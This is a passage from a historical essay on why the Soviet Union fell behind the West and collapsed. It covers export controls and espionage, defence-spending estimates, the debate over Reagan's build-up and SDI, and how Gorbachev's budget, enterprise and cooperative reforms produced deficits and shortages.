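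Western governments tried to widen the gap. From 1950 the United States and its allies used CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to agree on goods they would not sell to Communist countries. Its lists later included powerful computers, chipmaking equipment and precision machine tools. Each government enforced the rules on its own companies, and some governments did so loosely. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied equipment that helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers.

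CoCom's export controls made computers and chipmaking tools more expensive and slower to obtain, but they cannot explain the failure of OGAS or the habits of factory managers. The Soviet Union was also partly responsible for its own isolation, since its laws barred foreign companies from investing there from the 1920s until 1987.

The Soviet Union often stole the technology it could not buy. In 1970 the KGB set up Directorate T, with an operating arm called Line X, to collect Western research (Oleson 2024, *Farewell Dossier*). The best evidence about this effort comes from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel who gave French intelligence photographs of 4,000 documents under the code name Farewell. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in the summer of 1981. The main American account is *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss 1996). Weiss was not a neutral observer, because he had worked on the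 response as a National Security Council official.

The spying and Vetrov's betrayal of it are well documented, but the sabotage that followed is less so. Weiss wrote that the CIA planted flawed designs and components where Line X would collect them, and that some ended up in Soviet factories and military equipment. The most famous story comes from Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the US Air Force, who claimed in 2004 that doctored control software had caused an enormous explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. Historians dispute the story, no Soviet record has confirmed it, and a former KGB officer from the region denied it, so it should not be used to explain the Soviet decline.

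Even successful theft of technology had limited value. Brooks and Wohlforth note that Vladimir Putin, a former KGB officer, recalled agents growing frustrated because the Soviet economy could not absorb the industrial secrets they gathered. Technology failed to spread largely because of this weakness. A rival whose companies competed to use what they copied would be much harder to keep behind.

### Ogarkov's warning and the Politburo

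Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984, saw a military danger in the lag. The United States was learning to link sensors, computers and guided weapons so that it could find a tank column far behind the front and destroy it within minutes. Soviet plans for a war in Europe depended on such columns. Ogarkov argued publicly that these conventional weapons were approaching the effectiveness of nuclear ones. In 1983 he told the American journalist Leslie Gelb that modern military power rested on computers. American children played with them, he said, while some offices of the Soviet Defence Ministry still had none. The leadership removed him the following year.

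Precision weapons did little to weaken Soviet second-strike capability. They mattered because the Soviet government wanted to dominate half of Europe and rank as America's equal, and they would have mattered much less if it had only wanted to be safe.

Ogarkov's deputy, General Makhmut Gareev, wanted a crash programme in microelectronics on the scale of the earlier nuclear weapons programme. But the Soviet Union had managed that effort in the 1950s, when its economy was growing fastest. By Gorbachev's figures, the military already took 20 of the 25 billion roubles the country spent on science, so little was left to divert.

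The Politburo knew that the Soviet Union was losing ground. Trachtenberg, in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, cites historian Mark Kramer's finding that Politburo transcripts from as early as 1980 were "full of apprehensive comments about the Soviet Union's relative power". On 4 October 1986 Gorbachev told the Politburo that the country would lose another round of the arms race because "we are already at the limit of our capabilities". He also expected Japan and West Germany to add their strength to America's. He was speaking about the arms race in general, including American missile defence, not only computers.

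These records show that the lag worried Soviet leaders, but they are weaker evidence that it determined their decisions. Brezhnev, Andropov and Chernenko shared the worry, but none of them changed course as drastically as Gorbachev did. Gorbachev also had good reason to tell sceptical colleagues that his changes were necessary, whatever his own motives were.

### Did decline or ideas decide the response?

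Political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth think that the economic pressure made retreat the likely choice. They argue that Soviet growth was faltering just as Western companies were turning to partnerships to develop technology. In information technology and biotechnology, firms formed about 6.5 partnerships a year in the early 1970s and 271 a year in 1984–87. By many estimates, over 90 per cent of such partnerships in the 1980s were within North America, Western Europe and Japan. They were most common in industries such as microelectronics, computers and aerospace, which also supplied the military.

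Russia had traditionally responded to falling behind by squeezing consumers to pay for a technological push, but this had become far more expensive because the Soviet bloc had to invent and make nearly everything itself. Joining the world economy looked more promising, but the West would relax its export controls only if Moscow moderated its foreign policy. On this account, the computing lag gave even a hard-liner a reason to favour retreat.

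Brooks and Wohlforth find that many hard-liners shared Gorbachev's diagnosis of the country's position. If new ideas had driven the change, officials who rejected those ideas should have disagreed with him. Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister who joined the 1991 coup against Gorbachev, later said that the country "simply lacked the power" to oppose the whole of NATO. Valery Boldin, Gorbachev's chief of staff and another plotter, attributed much of the technological lag to isolation from world markets. Their testimony deserves some weight because people who blamed Gorbachev for the collapse had a motive to claim that the old course was affordable.

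English's *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* (2002) accepts that economic decline was necessary for reform to begin but denies that it was sufficient. English thinks that most of the old leadership would have muddled through indefinitely. Hard-liners obstructed arms control where they could, and he attributes statements of support like Yazov's to careerism. He argues that Gorbachev intended radical change from the start, out of conviction. America's *Rethinking New Thinking* (2001), a review of English's earlier book, credits it with refuting the idea that Soviet society stopped rethinking its past and future when the post-Stalin thaw ended in the mid-1960s. If the new ideas were already developing then, the decline of the late 1970s cannot have created them, though it may explain why they won.

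In their rejoinder, *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2002) say they called retreat the most likely response, never an inevitable one. They also say they care less about where the new ideas came from than about why sceptics accepted them. The disagreement is then about probability, and English does not say how probable he thinks the alternatives were.

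Both sides cite the plan that Gareev said he and Ogarkov had favoured. The Soviet Union would have abandoned its Third World clients, avoided the war in Afghanistan, stopped matching American weapons one for one, and reduced both its army and its presence in Eastern Europe. English offers the plan as an alternative to Gorbachev's course. Brooks and Wohlforth reply that it was a larger retreat than Gorbachev carried out before 1988. They are right about its size, but Gareev wanted to save money on the empire and spend it on microelectronics so that the Soviet Union could go on competing. A technological lead could force a rival to economise like this without ending the rivalry.

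Better evidence on timing would help settle the matter. If private papers from 1985 and 1986 showed Gorbachev already planning deep unilateral cuts, English's case would be much stronger. The evidence so far mostly favours Brooks and Wohlforth, because Gorbachev at first approved higher military spending and made his most dramatic concessions after his early economic measures had failed. Evidence that another contender for the leadership in 1985 had a costed plan for continuing the rivalry, with powerful backers, would show that Gorbachev's selection mattered a great deal. Officials' views from before Gorbachev promoted them would be better evidence than their memoirs, since careerism could not explain the earlier views.

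Nuclear weapons complicate both accounts. Craig (2012), in *The end of the cold war and soviet collapse*, argues that no explanation can succeed without making them central. Brooks and Wohlforth mention them only briefly, as a margin of safety that made retreat easier to accept. That could be important for the claim that a nuclear rival can be outgrown, because a secure arsenal may make a peaceful retreat more likely. A government that does not fear invasion can give up allies and cut its army at less risk.

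Neither side explains all four outcomes. Brooks and Wohlforth explain the retreat from the rivalry well, but on Eastern Europe they explain only why Moscow wanted to spend less there. They think Gorbachev would happily have kept the region if its people had not organised against their governments. English's emphasis on conviction better explains why he let it go. It may also help explain the end of Party rule, since a shortage of computers was no reason to hold contested elections. The dispute does not cover the break-up of the Soviet Union, which Brooks and Wohlforth expressly exclude. Yazov and Boldin accepted the retreat from the Cold War, but in August 1991 they joined a coup to keep the country together.

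## The cost of the arms race and the Strategic Defense Initiative

Many people credit Ronald Reagan with ending the Cold War. They argue that his administration built up the American armed forces in the 1980s until the Soviet Union ruined itself trying to keep pace. For this to be right, American spending must have pushed Soviet spending up, and the extra cost must have been large enough to change what Soviet leaders did. Showing that the Soviet defence burden was heavy is not enough, because the country had carried a heavy one for decades.

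### What the Soviet Union spent

In the 1970s and early 1980s the published Soviet budget put defence spending at 17 to 18 billion roubles a year, which in 1980 was less than 3 per cent of national output. *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?* (Harrison 2003) calls this a transparent lie. Former officials later explained that the government had moved weapons purchases and military research into the budget for the civilian economy, so the published figure covered little more than pay and upkeep.

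Western analysts had to estimate Soviet military spending by other methods. The CIA counted Soviet tanks, ships and troops, estimated what each would cost in dollars, and converted the total into roubles. William Lee, a former CIA employee who became a critic of the agency, subtracted what had gone to civilian users from the output of the Soviet machinery industry and treated most of the remainder as weapons. That method magnifies small errors. If machinery output is 100 and civilian users took 80, a 5 per cent error in the civilian figure changes the remainder of 20 by a fifth. Dmitri Steinberg, an independent scholar, tried to reconstruct military production that he believed the Soviet national accounts left out.

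Harrison compares their results for 1980 with those of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

| Estimate for 1980 | Billion roubles | Per cent of GNP |
|---|---|---|
| DIA | 96–107 | 15.5–17.3 |
| Lee | 93–106 | 15.0–17.1 |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2 |
| Steinberg | 81 | 13.1 |
| Soviet budget, as restated in 1989 | 49 | 7.9 |
| SIPRI | 49 | 7.9 |
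| Soviet budget, as published at the time | 17 | 2.8 |

Until 1976 the CIA estimated that defence took 6 to 8 per cent of Soviet output. Then it obtained a Soviet figure of 50 billion roubles for defence spending in 1970, more than twice its own estimate. The agency maintained that it was already revising its prices and would have raised the estimate anyway. *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets*, an article from the time, describes covertly obtained cost data, including some on shipbuilding, that had contradicted the agency's figures. After the revision, the CIA put the burden at 11 to 13 per cent of output for the whole period from 1967 to 1977.

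The CIA had mostly underestimated what each weapon cost the Soviet economy, not the size of the Soviet army. The new figure therefore meant that the Soviet arms industry was less efficient than Americans had believed, which supports the argument that military spending hurt the Soviet Union.

Soviet leaders began to admit to higher military spending in 1989. In March the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, still claimed that the military took 3 per cent of output, but on 30 May Gorbachev put it at 9 per cent, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy*. The official total for that year was 77.3 billion roubles. Two former officials later added about 15 billion for items such as reserve factory capacity, which brought the share to 10 per cent. Steinberg questioned statisticians and defence managers in Moscow in 1990 and 1991 and could not raise the estimate for 1989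 above 133 billion roubles, or about 14 per cent of output.

Part of the remaining gap probably comes from prices. Because the state subsidised arms factories, a rouble spent by the Defence Ministry bought perhaps three to four times as much machinery as one spent by a civilian buyer. The 1989 figures could therefore accurately record what the military paid and still understate what the economy gave up.

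In 1991 or 1992 the economist Peter Wiles received an unsolicited photocopy of what appeared to be a secret report from January 1981, signed by a Party official named Konoplev. It puts defence spending in 1980 at 166 billion roubles, about 27 per cent of output. If it is genuine, every estimate of the defence burden should be raised. Harrison published the figures but had serious doubts about them, because upkeep of the armed forces is exactly 40 per cent of the total and weapons exactly 25 per cent, and actual spending never divides so neatly. He gave the report 21 points out of 40 for authenticity. The most plausible estimate is still a burden in the low or middle teens as a percentage of output.

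The American burden was about half of that. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* puts the Pentagon's budget at 6.7 per cent of American output. Most of the difference came from the relative size of the two economies. If Soviet output was 55 per cent of American output, as the CIA thought, the Soviet Union had to spend about 12 per cent of its own output to match American spending. The CIA also estimated that Soviet military programmes in 1983 would have cost $235 billion at American prices, 15 per cent more than the $204 billion the United States spent. Including that margin brings the Soviet burden to about 14 per cent.

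The Soviet defence burden was heavy because the Soviet Union was poorer than the United States but insisted on forces at least as large. It would have been just as heavy if the two economies had grown at the same rate.

### Reagan's directive of January 1983

Reagan set out his policy in a secret order, National Security Decision Directive 75, *U.S. Relations with the USSR*, on 17 January 1983. According to the U.S. State Department, Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia working for the National Security Council, drafted it. The directive kept the "primary focus" on containing and over time reversing Soviet expansion. It also directed the government to promote a more pluralistic system inside the Soviet Union "within the narrow limits available to us", and to negotiate agreements that served American interests.

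The directive contains no plan to bankrupt the Soviet Union or break it up. Reagan justified the military build-up as a way to deter attack and persuade Soviet leaders that America would never accept second place. The instructions closest to economic warfare are to keep military technology from Moscow and to avoid "unduly easing the burden of Soviet resource allocation decisions", so that pressure for structural change would continue. But the directive also permits unsubsidised trade in non-strategic goods such as grain, which the Soviet Union badly needed.

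Reagan and his advisers did not expect quick results. The directive describes a policy "for the long haul", forecasts five to ten years of uncertainty, and notes that American resources fell short of what the strategy required. It also promises Moscow important benefits in return for restraint. The administration wanted to pressure the Soviet system, but the collapse of 1991 went far beyond any aim it had written down.

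### What SDI proposed

Two months later, on 23 March 1983, Reagan announced a programme to research defences that could destroy Soviet missiles before they reached American soil. It became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. The White House's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984), the directive that formally established the programme, argues that deterrence through retaliation had worked so far but faced destabilising developments in the next generation.

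SDI was meant to attack missiles at several stages of flight. During the first few minutes, a missile's engines burn brightly, making it easy to detect, and a single hit destroys all its warheads because they are still on board. However, the defender needs weapons in space to reach it in time. The warheads then separate and coast through space among decoys, which gives the defender more time but many more targets. In the last minute or so, ground-based interceptors can try to stop the remaining warheads. SDI researchers studied lasers, particle beams and small interceptors that would collide with their targets, but few of these weapons existed in usable form.

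Even a partial missile defence could threaten second-strike capability. If the Soviet Union had 10,000 warheads and an American defence could stop 1,000, the defence would be nearly useless against a full Soviet attack. But if the United States struck first and left only 1,000 Soviet warheads intact, the same defence could stop the entire retaliation. Unlike the precision weapons that worried Marshal Ogarkov, SDI could therefore threaten the one capability that a nuclear state cannot safely give up. American intelligence analysts applied the same reasoning to Soviet missile defences.

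### The Soviet response to SDI

In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig (2017) uses official Soviet documents to examine Moscow's reaction to SDI and concludes that the programme was not decisive in advancing arms control. Most of the documents come from Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990 and kept copies of papers and notes from meetings.

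Soviet leaders denounced Reagan's speech at once, but for the first year or two they had little idea how large the programme would be. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The defence industry was more enthusiastic, since it could use an American programme to argue for funding its own. In July 1985, four months after Gorbachev took office, the leadership approved two very large research programmes. D-20 covered ground-based defences, chiefly around Moscow, while SK-1000 covered space weapons and nearly every Soviet launcher and satellite then under development. The aim was to have the technology ready by 1995, with no commitment to deploy it.

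Podvig found that most of the projects were older than SDI, although they look like the arms race of the popular account. The space laser Skif, for example, dated from 1976. Designers had put existing work under a new heading, probably to make its funding more secure. Workers hurried to finish a test version of Skif, which flew in May 1987 without a working weapon and failed to reach orbit because of a software error. By then Gorbachev saw the project as an obstacle to an agreement with Washington, and work on it stopped by September.

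Soviet planners had meanwhile turned to cheaper ways of defeating a shield. In October 1986, two days after the summit in Reykjavik, the Politburo asked for countermeasures. Engineers proposed missiles with shorter boost phases, missiles that rotated so that a laser could not heat one spot, and a missile that split into as many as ten parts early in flight. Another programme, Kontseptsiya-R, would attack the American satellites directly. The Soviets estimated that it would cost about 5 per cent as much as D-20 and less than 1 per cent as much as SK-1000. The comparison with D-20 is better evidence of a bargain, because SK-1000 included expensive projects such as the Mir space station.

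Podvig finds no evidence that SDI or the Soviet response to it raised the defence burden substantially. Most projects never got past the planning stage. Because Soviet cost figures are unreliable, he judges mainly by what engineers built and tested, which is sensible but could miss some research spending. The United States also never built the shield, so the evidence doesn't cover the effect of a working one, which might have forced the Soviet Union to buy far more missiles.

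At Reykjavik, Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons, then withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to restrict SDI. In 1987, once Soviet officials had detailed plans for countermeasures, they dropped that demand and signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The agreement came after Soviet fear of SDI had faded, which suggests that this fear did not produce the concessions.

### Soviet spending from 1980 to 1990

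American military budgets rose by roughly half in real terms between 1980 and 1985. If Moscow had tried to keep up, Soviet spending should have accelerated soon afterwards. The table combines estimates that American intelligence agencies and the Pentagon published at the time and sets Soviet spending in 1980 at 100.

| Year | Change in Soviet military spending, per cent | Index, 1980 = 100 | American spending |
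|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | about +2 | 102 | rising |
| 1982 | about +2 | 104 | rising |
| 1983 | about +2 | 106 | rising |
| 1984 | about +2 | 108 | rising |
| 1985 | about +2 | 110 | rising |
| 1986 | about +3 | 114 | falling |
| 1987 | about +3 | 117 | falling |
| 1988 | about +3 | 121 | falling |
| 1989 | −4 to −5 | 115 | falling |
| 1990 | about −8 | 106 | falling |

The entries up to 1988 are multi-year averages, so they hide some variation. According to The Sun, the CIA and the DIA agreed that weapons purchases were almost flat from 1977 to 1983 but disagreed about how much they rose in 1983 itself. The last row uses the fall in the published Soviet defence budget, from 77.3 to about 71 billion roubles, without adjusting for inflation.

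Soviet military spending barely reacted while the American build-up was under way. Its growth had slowed in the mid-1970s, long before Reagan took office, and Robert Gates, then deputy director of the CIA, suggested that Soviet leaders had perhaps considered the threat manageable. Growth picked up after 1985. The Pentagon estimated it at 3 per cent a year from 1985 to 1988, a period when American spending was falling by about 2 per cent a year (Los Angeles Times, 1990). *Soviets Must Do More to Reach Arms Cut Goal, U.S. Says* (Los Angeles Times) reports that in 1988 Soviet military spending was growing twice as fast as the economy.

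This acceleration is the best statistical evidence that the Soviet Union responded to Reagan's military build-up. Weapons take years to develop, and Soviet officials drew up the plan for 1986 to 1990 when that build-up was at its height. But the extra cost was small. If growth had stayed at 2 per cent after 1985, military spending in 1988 would have been about 3 per cent lower, a saving of less than half a per cent of Soviet output. Even if one attributes all the growth since 1980 to Reagan, the 1988 cost was about 2.6 per cent of output.

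A small increase could still matter if the economy had little to spare. In a model Harrison describes, a state needs a minimum level of investment to replace worn-out equipment, of consumption to keep people working and loyal, and of military force to deter attack. Suppose these take 30, 50 and 15 per cent of output, leaving 5 per cent free. If American spending raises the military minimum to 22 per cent, the total exceeds output and the state can no longer meet all three minimums.

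Harrison doubts that the model fits. Such minimums are rarely sharp, and people have put up with much greater hardship, as Germans did during the Second World War. Gorbachev also showed that the military minimum was partly a matter of judgement when he decided that the Soviet Union could be safe with less. The cuts that followed fell mainly on the army. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Cut Military Spending, Look Inward, Pentagon Finds* (1990) reports that tank production halved to about 1,700 in 1989, while long-range missile production continued at about the same pace. The economy began to collapse in 1990, after the military burden had started to fall, so the timing does not fit the claim that military spending crushed the state.

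### What lower spending could have bought

If the Soviet Union had cut defence spending from 15 per cent of output to 7, about the American level, it could have given the whole saving to consumers. Assuming consumption was 55 per cent of output, it would have risen to 63 per cent, a noticeable increase of about 15 per cent. At a growth rate of 1.8 per cent a year, the CIA's figure for the early 1980s, the same increase would have taken between seven and eight years.

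Moving resources from the military to consumption would raise the level of consumption only once. If the government spread the transfer over five years, consumption would grow nearly 3 percentage points a year faster during that time, then return to its old growth rate in the sixth year. Harrison makes the general point that a change in the military share alters the level of consumption but not its long-run growth. Studies of market economies have likewise found no consistent relation between military spending and growth.

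The government could have put the saving into investment instead. An extra 8 per cent of output might eventually have raised the capital stock by about a quarter. Going from 4 to 5 units of capital raises output by only 2 per cent in the earlier example with a low elasticity of substitution, and by 12 per cent in the Cobb-Douglas example. Either way, growth speeds up for some years and then slows again. A 12 per cent gain would be well worth having, but the Soviet Union already had steelworks and mines that had absorbed huge investments for very little return.

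Moving scientists from military to civilian work might have helped the economy more than moving steel, since the armed forces took four-fifths of the country's research money. Better civilian technology could have raised productivity year after year, but factory managers would still have lost their bonuses if they stopped production to install it. Lower military spending would have given a reformer time and goodwill, a substantial benefit, but it would not have repaired the economy.

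### The cost of the Afghan war

Some accounts also blame the war in Afghanistan for the financial strain. The 1983 directive called for keeping Soviet "political, military, and other costs" high in Afghanistan, and the United States supplied the Afghan resistance with arms, including portable Stinger anti-aircraft missiles from 1986. In June 1989 the Soviet prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, told parliament that the war had cost about 5 billion roubles a year. That was between 0.5 and 0.8 per cent of Soviet output, depending on the year.

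About 15,000 Soviet soldiers died in Afghanistan, and the political damage was worse than the financial cost. But an essay from the Hoover Institution classes the war as an incidental cause of the collapse, noting that America survived far greater losses in Vietnam. In October 1985, almost a year before the Stinger missiles arrived, Gorbachev won the Politburo's agreement in principle to withdraw. The missiles therefore did not start the retreat, though they may have increased the losses from delaying it.

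### The victory school and its critics

Peter Schweizer made the fullest case for Reagan in *Victory* (1994), which draws on interviews with members of the administration. According to Schweizer, CIA director William Casey and defence secretary Caspar Weinberger ran a coordinated campaign in which they restricted credit and technology, encouraged Saudi Arabia to produce more oil, supported the Solidarity trade union in Poland, armed the Afghans and chose weapons that the Soviet Union would struggle to match. SDI is only one part of his argument, so evidence that Soviet engineers could defeat a shield cheaply weakens only that part.

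Soviet testimony provides the best support for the victory school. In October 1986, Gorbachev warned that the country was at the limit of its capabilities. Aleksandr Bessmertnykh, a former Soviet foreign minister, told a 1993 Princeton conference that SDI had helped to speed the Soviet decline. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, also believes that it played some role, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*.

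This evidence supports a more careful version of the claim. Perhaps Soviet leaders never spent much more because they saw that they would lose an arms race and looked for a way out. The threat of one could then have worked without any visible rise in Soviet spending. This version is weak because it assumes that leaders respond to bad prospects by retreating, and the same prospects led Yuri Andropov to walk out of the arms talks in 1983.

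The political scientists Daniel Deudney and John Ikenberry gave the victory school its name when they criticized it in *Who Won the Cold War?* (1992). They argued that the build-up had at first hardened Soviet policy, and that Reagan's hatred of nuclear weapons mattered more than his military budgets because he shared it with Gorbachev. They also thought that nuclear deterrence had made reform safer by removing the fear of invasion.

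Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser from 1986, likewise denied that American pressure had forced the change. He maintained that Gorbachev wanted to end the arms race for the sake of reform at home and did not believe that the West would attack. Chernyaev was loyal to Gorbachev and had reason to present the retreat as a choice. But Chernyaev's own notes are the source for Gorbachev's October 1986 warning, so he was hardly hiding the economic pressure. He disputed that Reagan had created it. Democracy Digest's *Why the Soviet Union collapsed* reports that the historian Vladislav Zubok also finds the view that American pressure destroyed the Soviet Union less persuasive now.

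Reagan himself became more conciliatory during these years. In January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev came to power, he gave a speech about the common interests of ordinary Americans and Russians. At Geneva in November 1985, he and Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". At Reykjavik they discussed abolishing nuclear weapons, and in Moscow in 1988 Reagan said that his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to another era.

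Podvig shows that in 1985, Soviet officials who disliked the defence industry's programmes had no alternative to offer. The talks with Washington gave them one, and support moved from new weapons to agreements. A purely hostile America would have strengthened the people who wanted to keep building weapons.

Diplomacy can't be the whole explanation either. Reagan's January 1984 speech produced no Soviet concessions under Andropov or Chernenko, although Moscow agreed that November to reopen arms talks. The large concessions depended on Gorbachev, who faced real economic pressure. Supporters of the build-up can also argue that it gave Reagan the strength to bargain and the political cover to compromise. But when Gorbachev announced a cut of 500,000 troops in December 1988, American military spending had been falling for three years.

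## Gorbachev's reforms and the economic breakdown, 1985 to 1991

When Gorbachev took office in March 1985, the Soviet economy was growing slowly but the government could pay its bills. By the end of 1991 output was falling by about 15 per cent a year and the central government had almost no money. Military spending had risen only slightly and then fallen, so it cannot account for the decline. The main causes were the budget and the laws Gorbachev introduced to revive the economy.

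The table draws on *The Economy of the USSR* (1990), a joint study that Western leaders requested from the IMF, World Bank, OECD and EBRD in July 1990. The 1991 figures come from later estimates.

| Year | Output growth, per cent | Budget deficit, per cent of GDP | Growth in household money incomes, per cent | Growth in household purchases, per cent | Household saving, per cent of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
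| 1985 | 3.2 (average for 1981–85) | 2.4 | | | |
| 1986 | 2.3 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| 1987 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 7.6 |
| 1988 | 4.4 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 7.2 | 9.2 |
| 1989 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 13.1 | 9.5 | 12.0 |
| 1990 | −4.0 | 7.9 (plan) | 14.5 | 13.7 | 12.9 |
| 1991 | about −15 | 15 to 31 | | | |

The output figures are official and exaggerate growth. Output may not have grown at all in 1986 and 1987. Estimates of the 1991 deficit differ widely because they cover different accounts.

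### How the deficit opened

In May 1985 Gorbachev began a campaign against alcohol. The state cut production, raised prices and closed shops, and by 1987 legal consumption had fallen to 3.9 litres of pure alcohol per person. According to The Moscow Times (2015), mortality declined and there were fewer drink-related accidents in factories and on the roads.

But the state made and sold the alcohol, and it depended on the proceeds. According to von Geldern's *Gorbachev's Anti-Alcohol Campaign*, alcohol taxes brought in 25.4 billion roubles in 1979, more than income tax. Figures in *Soviet Union and Republics* (Keller 1992) show that alcohol's share of budget revenue fell from 12.2 per cent in 1981–85 to 9 per cent in 1987. Alcohol revenue thus fell from about 5.8 to 3.9 per cent of GDP, a drop equal to a little under a third of the increase in the deficit over the same period.

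The anti-alcohol campaign also left people with money they would otherwise have spent on vodka. Some bought sugar to distil their own, and sugar disappeared from the shops. Gorbachev later said the state should have acted gradually.

The rest of the deficit came from lower oil prices and higher spending. Between 1985 and 1987 revenue fell from 47.3 to 43.6 per cent of GDP, while spending rose from 49.7 to 52 per cent. Part of the extra spending went on modernising industry, a policy Gorbachev called "acceleration", but many of the new projects remained unfinished. To save foreign currency, the government cut imports from non-socialist countries by 14 per cent in 1986, which left people with less to buy.

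The government had almost no way to borrow from the public, so the state bank, Gosbank, lent it newly created money. The CIA's research paper *USSR* (1988) put the 1987 deficit at about 7 per cent of output, six times the 1984 level. Soviet citizens learned of the shortfall only in October 1988, when the finance minister, Boris Gostev, presented the first budget with an acknowledged deficit (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Move to Overcome Budget Deficit*).

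Most of the deficit appeared before Gorbachev introduced market reforms or competitive national elections. The anti-alcohol campaign and the surge in investment were traditional Soviet policies, and a more orthodox leader might have tried both.

### The enterprise law of 1987

At first, much of the new money did not reach the shops. A Soviet factory's bank balance mostly recorded transfers to other factories, and its manager could not use money meant for steel to raise wages. Gosbank usually cancelled whatever was left at the end of the year. In 1987 factories' deposits grew by about 33 per cent, while households' money grew by about 10 per cent.

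The Law on State Enterprise, which took effect in January 1988, weakened this barrier. It replaced compulsory output targets with "state orders" for specified goods and let factories sell anything they made beyond those orders. Factories could keep more of their profits, move money between accounts and set pay more freely. The law also provided for workers to elect their managers, which gave managers a reason to raise pay. Average wages rose by 3.7 per cent in 1987, 8.3 per cent in 1988 and 9.4 per cent in 1989.

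The law was supposed to raise output by letting factories profit from producing more. Ofer (1990), in *Macroeconomic Issues of Soviet Reforms*, explains why this failed. State orders still covered most industrial output, and a state agency still allocated most materials. A manager who wanted steel to make something for free sale was asked for a state order at the supply depot. He had money but could not buy what he needed to expand, so he raised wages or started another building. Losing money carried little risk for a factory, since the state would cover its losses.

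Fixed prices also encouraged factories to make the wrong goods. Suppose a factory can make 1,000 pairs of plain children's shoes, which cost 9 roubles a pair to produce and sell for 10. With the same workers, it can make 800 pairs of a "new" model that costs 15 roubles and sells for 20. Switching raises its profit from 1,000 to 4,000 roubles and the value of its output from 10,000 to 16,000 roubles. The factory appears far more productive, but the shops have 200 fewer pairs of shoes and no cheap ones.

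The IMF, World Bank, OECD and EBRD concluded that it was arguably a serious mistake to loosen controls on wages and finance without either freeing prices or making factories bear their losses. The government knew that prices were a problem, but when it had raised meat and butter prices in 1962, workers in Novocherkassk went on strike and troops killed more than twenty people. In November 1988 Gostev and the head of Gosplan all but ruled out early price reform (Los Angeles Times, 1988).

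Keeping retail prices fixed became more expensive. When the state paid farmers more for meat but charged shoppers the same, the budget had to cover the difference. Subsidies rose from 8.9 per cent of GDP in 1985 to a planned 11.8 per cent in 1990. According to *The State of Public Finance, Fiscal Policy, and the Budget in Russia*, the government made the problem worse by raising farm prices in autumn 1990 and wholesale industrial prices in January 1991 while leaving retail prices unchanged.

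### Cooperatives

The Law on Cooperatives of May 1988 allowed people to run restaurants, workshops and trading firms for profit and, for the most part, to set their own prices. By the end of 1989 about 3 million people worked in cooperatives or for themselves, out of a labour force of 139 million.

Cooperatives might have relieved some shortages, but the materials they needed were scarce and sold at low state prices. If the state sells timber at 100 roubles a load and builders will pay 300, anyone who buys at the state price can resell it for a profit of 200 roubles without producing anything. Some factory managers set up cooperatives alongside their own factories and sold goods through them at unregulated prices. Cooperatives could also withdraw cash more easily than state factories, which gave managers another way to turn bank balances into pay.

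Customers blamed the high prices on speculators, and local officials responded by restricting and harassing the cooperatives. With only about 2 per cent of the workforce, the cooperatives were too small to have caused the general shortage. They mattered more because they showed officials how to make money from state property.

### Money that nobody could spend

In a hypothetical country, households earn 100 roubles and spend it all on goods. The next year their incomes rise by 10 per cent, to 110 roubles, and the supply of goods rises by 2 per cent, to 102 roubles' worth at the old prices. If prices could move, they would rise by about 8 per cent and everything would sell. With fixed prices, households have 8 roubles they cannot spend, or about 7 per cent of their incomes.

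If the same thing happens again, incomes reach 121 and goods 104. Households add another 17 unspent roubles to the 8 they already had, so they now hold 25 roubles of unwanted cash, enough to buy almost a quarter of a year's goods. This total grows each year that incomes exceed the goods available.

When prices can't ration goods, queues and connections do. People who expect soap to run out also buy more than they need. If every household keeps six weeks' supply at home instead of two, the extra stock takes about a month's production off the shelves. Shops can therefore be empty while factories produce as much as ever. By official estimates, Soviet consumption rose by about 3 per cent in 1990, the year in which Moscow and Leningrad introduced rationing for a range of basic goods.

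The joint study estimated that by 1990 households and enterprises held about 250 billion roubles more than they wanted, or about a third of their financial assets. That estimate is uncertain because people had good reasons to save. They could not buy a car or refrigerator on credit and had to have cash ready when one came up for sale. Ofer did not think the savings rate was excessive by international standards, but he took its rapid rise as a sign of growing pressure.

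He also noted that Soviet citizens had feared confiscation ever since a currency reform in 1947 wiped out much of their cash. In January 1991 the government confirmed that fear by withdrawing 50- and 100-rouble notes and giving people three days to exchange limited amounts. This removed little of the excess money and gave people another reason to get rid of roubles.

### The political reforms

Gorbachev had good reason to combine economic and political reform. Party officials had removed Khrushchev in 1964 after he tried to reorganise the party, and Gorbachev expected them to obstruct him too. He hoped that journalists and voters would put pressure on officials from below. But the economic reforms also needed a government that could impose unpopular measures, and each political reform made such measures harder to impose.

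Glasnost allowed newspapers to report on poverty, pollution and official privilege. Local campaigners, sometimes allied with nationalists, forced polluting factories to close. Raising prices without warning also became very hard. An earlier Soviet government would have changed them overnight and dealt with the protests afterwards. In May 1990, however, the prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, told parliament that he planned to triple the price of bread and increase other food prices later. Shoppers emptied the stores within days, and parliament refused to approve the increase.

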